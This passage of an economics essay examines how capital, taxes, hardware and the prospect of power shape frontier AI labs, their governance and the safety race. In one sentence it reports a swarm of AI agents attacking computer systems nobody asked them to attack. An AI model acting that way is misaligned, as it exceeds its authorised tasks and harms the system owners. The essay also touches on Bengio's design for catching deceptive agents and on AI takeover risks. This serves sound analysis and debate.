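Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and registered one through his family office in 2017. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal.

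The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises, so the verdict doesn't settle whether money changed the mission. But two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm formed with Microsoft, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. One put the value it had created for the non-profit at around $200 billion. That would make the non-profit one of the richest charities in the world, though its wealth now depends on the success of the company it is supposed to oversee.

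### DeepMind: a buyer who stayed in charge

DeepMind, a British lab, sold itself to Google in 2014, before frontier models were especially expensive. Google then provided money and computers that few other buyers could have matched. These supported years of research that brought in little immediate revenue, including work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

DeepMind's founders later tried to recover some independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like those non-profits use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined lab now develops Google's commercial Gemini models.

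Google had little reason to agree. It already owned and funded the lab, so it would have lost control by granting independence without gaining any money. To get into a funding round, an early investor may accept limits on its power, but an existing owner has no such incentive.

### Anthropic: selling shares without selling control

Korinek and Vipra write that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction. The founders set up Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so investors could buy shares from the start. To stop those investors from taking charge, they later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority.

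Anthropic, which began partly as a protest against commercial pressure, has since raised money on the same scale as OpenAI. By June 2026 its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March, according to Michigan Public (2026).

In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders shares with extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft filing for a stock market listing, which would bring in many more outside shareholders. Since the trust controls who sits on the board, the extra votes would matter mainly for other decisions that go to shareholders.

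Shares with extra votes let a founder own a small part of a company and still outvote people who own more of it. Founders may want them to protect the mission, their own power or both, and you can't tell which from the shares themselves. Public shareholders would get a claim on Anthropic's profits but less say in how it earns them.

### Did capital change the mission?

The case that raising money changed an AI company is strongest for OpenAI. Each time the lab needed much more money, it loosened a limit on what investors could earn, and by 2025 one investor was prepared to halve a $40 billion commitment unless OpenAI changed its structure. OpenAI also gave up its profit cap just as the enormous profits it had designed the cap for began to look plausible. At DeepMind, by contrast, the owner refused to give the founders what they wanted.

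The alternative reading is that the founders kept as much of the mission as such an expensive technology allowed. A lab funded only by donations could not have trained a frontier model after about 2020, so a pure charity is not a realistic comparison. OpenAI's non-profit still appoints the board and owns a stake worth more than any fundraising campaign could have raised. Anthropic raised comparable sums while its trust gained the right to elect most of the directors.

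OpenAI and Anthropic both gave investors a large claim on future income but kept formal control. This suggests that investors cared more about income than votes, at least while they were competing to invest. DeepMind sold its future income and control at once, and could not regain control later. On this evidence, founders who want to protect a mission have most of their bargaining power before they sell, and those who need capital can still set some of the terms.

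However, formal control gives less power when a lab has to keep raising money, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Anthropic's trustees could choose a board that wanted to stop selling a profitable model, but the company would still owe five years of lease payments on tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lenders can also influence a lab without votes if it has already promised them its revenue. The trust therefore protects the mission better against a hostile shareholder than against pressure from the company's financial obligations.

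Both readings also assume that the mission required a frontier model. The founders could have stuck to cheaper research on safety, or on AI for particular scientific problems. They believed that they had to be at the frontier to influence how others used the technology, a belief tied to the race between labs. If they were right, the cost of compute forced most of the compromises on them; otherwise, they chose to take on an expense they could have avoided. Comparing today's frontier labs cannot settle whether they were right, because any founders who refused the money on those terms are no longer among them.

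## Which kinds of AI attract money, and which do not?

OpenAI and Anthropic both decided that they had to build frontier models, and in 2026 investors put far more money into that kind of AI than into any other. Start-ups of every kind raised a record $510 billion in the first half of the year, and these two companies took 43 per cent of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Both sell general models that can attempt almost any task on a computer, and they increasingly sell them as agents, which carry out a job of many steps without a person directing each one. By the end of September AI companies had raised $495.5 billion, or 71 per cent of all start-up funding, according to CB Insights figures in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). That was 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, in a fifth fewer deals.

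Investors do back other kinds of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old. The company aims to build AI that handles the physical world better than products like ChatGPT. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company whose AI only designs drugs, raised $5 billion late in the year. In NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*, one of its investors says the lab has found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into it. Isomorphic has now raised at least $7.7 billion without disclosing a clinical programme, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*, and regulators have yet to approve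 any AI-designed drug.

Scaling laws and drug patents affect different terms in the rule for what a funder builds. Scaling laws raise an investor's estimate of *p*, the chance of success, while drug patents raise *a*, the share of the value that the owner captures. An AI built for one purpose can therefore attract billions in investment if its owner can sell what the AI makes.

### Designs with less money behind them

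Some AI tools extend a worker's skills and leave the worker in charge. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a program that suggested replies to about 5,000 customer-support staff. Staff using it resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. Such tools are common in 2026, but it is hard to say how much money goes into them, because funding figures are sorted by company rather than by use, and the same general model can advise a support worker or answer the customer directly.

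The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different design, comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains that each service delivers a specific result with a set amount of time and resources. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others would help people build new services. Together, the services could eventually do everything a general AI could, without anyone building a single superintelligent system.

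Parts of this exist. The same essay lists BrainGPT, an open-source model that predicts the results of neuroscience experiments, and a program from FutureHouse that answers questions using biology papers. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, offers grants for more. These sums are tiny beside Isomorphic's funding, although Isomorphic's models are also narrow and build on AlphaFold, which some of the academic projects use too. Isomorphic probably attracts more money because it can patent its drugs, while anyone can copy an open-source research tool. Existing systems also follow Drexler's design only in part, because a general agent often coordinates the specialised programs. For example, Stanford's Virtual Lab puts one agent in charge of others that run AlphaFold2 and similar software.

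Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, wants an AI that predicts but has no goals, which he calls Scientist AI. In June 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worry that ordinary training gives models aims that nobody chose. A model learns to imitate people, who have aims, and developers then reward it for answers that people like. The paper's design is meant to remove both influences.

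1. Software labels the training text by source. "This investment cannot fail" becomes "the seller wrote in March that this investment cannot fail", which is a fact about the seller and leaves open whether the investment can fail.
2. Developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given all this evidence. They never reward it for what happens after it answers.
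3. Ordinary code decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a limit.

If an answer would raise the chance of some harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the odds would rise about tenfold. A fivefold limit would block that answer, while a twentyfold limit would allow it. The same check could screen the actions of other companies' agents.

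Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the training does not reward this. The proof does not cover misuse or unintentional errors. The paper gives requirements for the labelling in step 1 but no working method. There is no finished product yet, so a customer cannot compare Scientist AI with an agent.

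LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada would give C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The full amount would be several times what LawZero started with, but only about a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of the year.

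Private investors would have reasons to hesitate. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that an AI guarding against an agent must be at least as smart as the agent, so *K*, the up-front cost, could be as large as for a frontier model. Much of the benefit would go to people whom an agent might otherwise have harmed, most of whom would not be LawZero's customers. But we can't tell from LawZero's history whether investors would have refused, because it never offered them shares. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Governments have since become its largest backers. The ministers quoted in its announcement (LawZero, 2026) talk about national sovereignty as well as safety, so a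 control benefit may have helped to attract money to this alternative too.

### Why a firm might choose a replacement over a tool

Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) makes the best-known argument that incentives favour replacing workers. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers, managers and governments all have too much reason to pursue AI that imitates people. For researchers, matching a human is a clear target. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the work, and governments tax wages more heavily than machines. He calls this a trap because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change course.

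Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating humans wastes much of AI's potential. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery without the work of making it, but no vaccines. Most of the rise in living standards since then came from doing things that nobody could do before.

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make a related case in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). Automation takes tasks away from workers, they argue, and wages have historically kept up because other technologies created new tasks for people. They fear that AI research concentrates on automation and neglects technology that creates new tasks. For instance, software could track how each pupil learns and help teachers adapt their lessons. This would make teachers more useful, and schools might hire more of them. They worry most about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace a worker but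 hardly raises productivity.

Taxes can make so-so automation profitable. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective US tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers at $64,000 a year each, of which $16,000 goes to tax and $48,000 to the handler. The insurer can buy software that helps the handlers do better work, or software that replaces them and does the same work they did. For simplicity, software is untaxed. The figures below are yearly, in millions of dollars.

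| | Tool | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of better work | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wage bill saved | 0 | 6.4 |
| Cost of the AI | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Insurer's gain | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Insurer's gain with no tax on wages | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The insurer chooses the replacement. Without a tax on wages, the wage bill would be only $4.8 million for the same take-home pay, so the replacement would lose money and the insurer would buy the tool. The insurer's savings include $1.6 million in wage taxes that used to go to the government.

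Society loses if the handlers stay out of work, because the government's loss is larger than the insurer's gain, even before counting what the handlers lose. If they quickly find other jobs where they are equally productive and pay the same tax, replacing them is better for society too, by $0.2 million.

The tax also matters less as AI gets cheaper, because it changes the choice only when the two products bring in similar amounts, and falling computing costs make that less common. If the cost of both products halves, the tool brings in $1.5 million and the replacement $3.8 million. Without the tax the replacement would still bring in $2.2 million, so the insurer would choose it either way.

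Developers have their own reason to prefer replacements. The insurer would pay at most $2 million a year for the tool, but it might pay up to $6.4 million for the replacement. An investor who believes agents can do whole jobs can therefore hope for a share of the world's payrolls, which are far larger than software budgets.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can extend another person's skills. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spent years memorising, and many more people could then drive passengers for a living. This makes it hard to tell in advance whether a technology is a tool or a replacement, as a subsidy for tools would require. The evidence that firms automate too much is also weak, since Acemoglu's estimate of the distortion falls to nearly zero once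 its units are corrected. The incentive to replace workers is real, but nobody has measured well how much it has skewed AI research.

### What money does to research before there is a product

Companies' influence on AI research is easier to measure. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. US civilian agencies set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research in 2021, about as much as DeepMind alone had spent in 2019. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* finds that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023, but that universities still produce more of the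 most-cited papers.

Universities can no longer build the largest models, but they still influence ideas. Some evidence suggests that companies narrow the range of AI research. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that research involving companies covered fewer topics than academic research and was more influential. Their data predate ChatGPT.

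The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, makes a stronger claim. Myers West writes in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of firms have set AI's direction for over a decade by influencing which careers pay, what earns prestige at conferences and what counts as cutting-edge. The institute's report *Artificial Power* (2025) adds that it is no coincidence that the belief in ever larger models suits the companies that own the computers.

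However, part of this argument conflicts with the paper's own chronology, in which the technology giants moved in around 2012, as it became apparent that more data and computing power improved results. That year's breakthrough came from a University of Toronto team that trained an image-recognition network on two graphics chips made for video games. So the companies did not invent the approach to suit themselves. Their money may still have kept researchers from pursuing other approaches afterwards, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

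Funders can also redirect the work of people who never join a company. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how founders, academics and charities in 2023 had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or as a criticism of it, to get funding. Many grant-makers also changed their priorities for fear of being left behind. The paper does not count how often this happened, but this pressure would explain how a boom in one kind of AI affects research that AI investors don't fund.

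Hardware can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had the main algorithms for neural networks by the 1980s, but these needed vast numbers of simple calculations at once, which ordinary processors did badly. Neural networks lost out for decades, until graphics chips turned out to do such calculations well. By Hooker's account, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later researchers managed the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

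Gamers had paid for those chips, so the first win was luck. Since then, chip makers have designed chips for the approach that won. In 2024, for instance, the start-up Etched raised $120 million for a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A researcher whose idea needs a different kind of calculation now has to show that it works on machines built for a rival approach. This is the kind of path dependence that Acemoglu's *δ* measures, but it comes from the equipment researchers buy rather than from what they know.

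A lack of suitable chips will not keep Scientist AI small. Its Predictor is a neural network, and Nvidia donated computing resources to help develop it, according to LawZero (2026).

### The futures that company leaders describe

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared public vision of a desirable future that science and technology would make possible. They first used it to compare countries. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies it to two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Such visions can help to fulfil themselves, because investors and engineers who believe in them provide the money and work they need.

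Altman's essay is confident and about 1,000 words long, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications, but Barkett finds the same rhetorical structure in both. Each writer distances himself from hype before making enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan. Each presents AI as a continuation of human progress, so that building it hardly looks like anyone's decision. Both acknowledge risks but don't scale back their predictions. Neither mentions revenue, investors or competitors, although the future each describes needs companies like his own.

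Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so the likeness between the essays probably comes from the position both firms are in. Two essays are a small basis for this, and there is no comparison group. Bengio's appeals for LawZero might have much the same structure, in which case it would be common to anyone raising money for a new technology. The method is also loose. It counts Altman's single sentence about risk and Amodei's long discussion of what could slow AI down as the same move, and it seems that almost anything either wrote about risk would count too. Barkett does not claim that readers believed the essays, and concedes that they may partly be ordinary signals to investors and regulators. The study gives good reason to notice what such essays leave out, but it cannot show that they affected where money went.

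### Did general models win because they work better?

A simpler explanation for where the money went is that general models and agents work better and customers want them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that for 70 years general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods that build in human expertise, in chess, Go, speech and vision. Specialised language models have had similar trouble. Bloomberg trained one for finance in 2023, and within months researchers found that the general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several financial tests.

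Agents may have a built-in advantage over tools as well. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools are slow and expensive to use because a person has to read their advice and act on it. A system that can choose its own experiments and calculations should also learn faster than one that only answers questions. If so, developers who set out to build a tool will keep finding reasons to let it act.

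Customers seem to agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic collect most of what AI start-ups earn, as The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reported in May 2026. Businesses that build Anthropic's models into their own software mostly hand over whole tasks. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 per cent of such use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat app. Investors will also fund something different when they think it will work, as they have with LeCun's company and Isomorphic.

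This is a strong case, and it is probably right about language models compared with older narrow software. It is weaker for designs that nobody has tried at scale. Revenue shares compare products that have received hundreds of billions of dollars in investment with products that have not. Light-water reactors similarly had decades of improvement that rival designs did not. Incentives also affect demand. The customer for an agent is often an employer, and the insurer in the example wanted the replacement only because of a tax.

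In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues compared start-up funding with what workers want. They asked 1,500 American workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over, and matched the tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. About 41 per cent of the matches fell on tasks that workers did not want automated. Workers favoured automation for only 46 per cent of tasks, so start-ups spread at random would have done no better, and the 41 per cent figure is not evidence of bias.

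A change in taxes would be more informative, because it alters the reward for replacing workers without changing the technology. The 2017 tax cut reduced the tax on equipment by different amounts for different firms. If the firms that gained most then bought more machines that replace workers and fewer that help them than similar firms did, incentives must be part of the explanation. If both groups changed in the same way, better technology is the more likely cause.

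The obvious test for Scientist AI is to train a Predictor and an ordinary model with the same modest amount of computing power, repeat this at several sizes, and compare how fast they improve. LawZero can now afford to do this. If the Predictor improves as fast on questions that customers would pay to have answered, lack of money is the best explanation for why it isn't at the frontier. If it needs ten times as much computing power for the same accuracy, investors had a good commercial reason to invest elsewhere, though governments might still want it as a guard.

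## Does the prospect of power drive the race to build powerful AI?

An AI agent that can do whole jobs could earn its owner a share of what the world's employers pay their workers. The owner would also no longer need those workers, which is a kind of power however much the agent earns. That power is part of *B*, the control benefit in the rule for what a funder builds. I know of no clear case in the history of factories and drug companies where a private owner gave up income for *B*. The possible *B* is far larger with frontier AI, so it may influence the labs, their investors and governments more.

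### Why AI might give its owners unusual power

People with grand plans have always needed other people to carry them out. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to convince these workers that the plan is at least acceptable, and the workers can refuse, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when the board dismissed Sam Altman. An owner with a workforce of AI systems would have far fewer people to convince.

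Hadshar writes about power concentration, in which a small group that others cannot check makes a growing share of important decisions. She first argues that automation would move much of the money employers spend on labour, roughly $50 trillion a year or about half of world output, from workers to the owners of AI.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument to governments. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because the state's money comes from oil. Governments build schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people work more and pay more tax. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to look after its people and more reason to please the companies.

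Voters could still insist on a share of the wealth from AI, as Norwegians have with their oil. Pessimists answer that ordinary people won the vote partly because rulers needed them as workers and soldiers, so they might lose it once they are no longer needed. That conclusion seems hasty, because pensioners no longer work and parties still compete for their votes. But pensioners are a minority with working children, so they are only weak evidence of what would happen in a country where hardly anyone works.

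The gains may also go mainly to whoever has the best system. In a lawsuit or a takeover battle, where the second-best side loses, a slightly better model can be worth most of the money at stake, but it is worth almost nothing extra for translating a menu, which a cheap model can do well enough. Labs already use some models internally without releasing them.

AI that speeds up AI research could help whoever is ahead widen their lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of this speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

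If AI speeds up AI research, a lab's lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and research doubles in speed once a lab's models are good enough to help. In the three months before the follower's research speeds up too, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old pace. The gap in capability doubles, but the follower is still three months behind. With a twentyfold speed-up, those three months would give the leader five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap in time would grow only if the leader used its advantage to take away the follower's customers, chips or staff.

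At the extreme, Hadshar warns, a small group with enough AI at its command might seize control of a government.

### Who would stop it?

Any of these steps could fail. 80,000 Hours lists several ways power might stay distributed. AI research may be hard to speed up for long, which would let laggards catch up. Competition may keep good models cheap and widely available, which would even out differences between people. Governments may tax the gains and restrict the uses. People who suspect that their AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, may also hesitate to rely on it in a bid for power.

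Hadshar's most hopeful point is that nearly everyone would lose if power became extremely concentrated, including most people who are powerful now. Some of them already recognize this. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed outside evaluators for AI labs in September but insisted that a handful of entities must not control the technology. He has a commercial reason to say this as well as a civic one, because Microsoft sells software to companies that a single dominant lab could squeeze. His commercial motive supports Hadshar's point, which rests on self-interest.

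But powerful people can also share in someone else's power, at least for a while. In the Bloomberg column *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, Mukunda (2026) compares the AI labs with the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India. Its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the company's shares or took its money. Many members of Parliament profited from the company, even though they had less power over India than they might have had. Britain took over the company's lands and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

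Hadshar also concedes that people can only resist what they can see. If progress is very fast, or labs work in secret, the people with most to lose may find out late. So the replies make extreme concentration of power less likely without ruling it out. A lab or government can still have an incentive to race, because it only has to think that the winner might gain great power, not be sure of it.

### How a prize for winning can cost safety

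*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how such a prize affects safety.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *m*. A large *m* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
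4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.595, and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so it cuts its safety too, and both keep cutting.

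The teams stop cutting safety at *s* = 0.5. A further cut of 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But the cut would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of a disaster is one half, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

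Knowing more makes things worse for these two. Suppose their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and everybody knows it. The stronger team can afford a safety level of 0.3 and no more. At 0.4, for example, its score would be 0.5, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety below 0.1. So the leader's safety equals its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. (With lower enmity the limit is the lead divided by *e*, because the weaker team is less desperate.)

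Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *m* = 2 | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

*Where a column does not give them, m and e are both 1.*

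Lower enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger *m*. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. At high enmity it is also safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, but at low enmity the reverse can be true, as in the *e* = 0.5 column.

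The zeros in the table are too optimistic. The model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly, but nobody yet knows how to make real AI completely safe, even by going slowly. The teams in the model also can't negotiate, and they race only once. Still, the model shows that a race can end badly even if nobody in it is reckless or malicious.

The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, so rivals have to copy it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If better staff and customers restored half of the speed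 lost to precautions, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling *m*, and the disaster rates would fall to those in the *m* = 2 column.

That would be a large improvement, but Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a lab in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore runs two races and draws others into both. If he is right that even the safest lab's standards are far too low, the strategy's benefits do not justify the added racing.

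### Power, fear and profit

The number *e* does not show why a team minds losing. The team may want the power for itself, fear what a rival would do with it, or want monopoly profits. All three motives raise *e*, but a promise affects each differently.

Suppose two funders are each considering a project that costs 8 and would earn 6. Neither would build it for the income alone. If only one builds, it gains power over the other, who loses 5. If both build, neither gains power over the other and each loses 2. The table gives one funder's payoffs.

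| Motive | Choice | If the other refuses | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear only | refuse | 0 | −5 |
| | build | −2 | −2 |
| Fear, and power valued at 4 | refuse | 0 | −5 |
| | build | 2 | −2 |

A funder motivated only by fear won't build unless it expects the other to build. Two such funders could both stop at once if each could check that the other had stopped. If they also value power over the other at 4, building is better whatever the other does, so each has a reason to break a promise to stop. A monopoly profit of 4 would have the same effect, except that a funder that wants only money can be paid to stop.

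People in the field talk about fear more than any other motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded *Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, which is what people in the fear-only game ought to ask for.

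Such statements are weak evidence of motive, though, because somebody who wanted power would also say that a worse person might get it first. The 2017 emails between OpenAI's founders are better evidence because they were private, but they could reflect either a desire for power or a desire to keep it from someone worse.

Mukunda judges the labs by their conduct. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat among national leaders at the 2026 G7 summit in France, and AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York. He argues that power, unlike wealth, cannot increase for everyone, so giving summit seats to people who represent only themselves and their investors leaves less power for those who represent everyone else. The primary is weaker evidence of a wish for power. AI companies and their leaders were split between candidates, the winner had co-sponsored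 an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, and tobacco and oil companies also spend money on politics to protect their profits. Mukunda thinks the spending still worked, because every politician now knows that the industry will pay to defeat someone it dislikes.

His most interesting example doesn't fit his argument. Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense because it would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons. A company that only wanted income would have taken the customer's money, but Anthropic put some at risk to keep a say in what a government does with its models. The motive may have been conscience, but being able to tell an army what it may not do is a form of power.

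As for profit, Mukunda argues that the labs' valuations make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly, but the arithmetic doesn't quite support this. A funding round in the first half of 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At 25 times annual profit, a normal multiple for a company that investors expect to grow, Anthropic would need to earn about $39 billion a year. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, it would need about $193 billion of annual revenue, roughly four times the rate it had reached by May. The profit would be less than a thousandth of what the world spends on labour, so if AI took over even a few per cent of that work, there would be room for several labs of this size.

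The labs must keep charging well above cost to justify their valuations. Fierce competition could stop them, as it did in 2024. Investors are therefore betting that the labs will have some market power, and perhaps that a few will win, but not necessarily that only one will. That bet is enough to explain much of the investment without assuming that anyone wants to rule.

Governments' motives are harder to infer, because a state that fears a rival and a state that wants to dominate it will do much the same things. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued in September that a slowdown would only let adversaries without the same safety concerns catch up (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, giving up sales to keep its lead. Income therefore cannot be the whole motive, though American chip makers bear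 most of the cost and the officials who decide bear hardly any. The White House has also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which makes more sense if it partly fears accidents than if it only wants to win.

### The slowdown of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several leading labs said they would slow down, which suggests that the wish to win is not all that matters to them.

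Amodei gave two reasons in his essay, published on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up AI research so much that the technology might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

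Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Altman wrote on X that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against the idea of a slowdown. One large lab that keeps going can be enough to worry the others.

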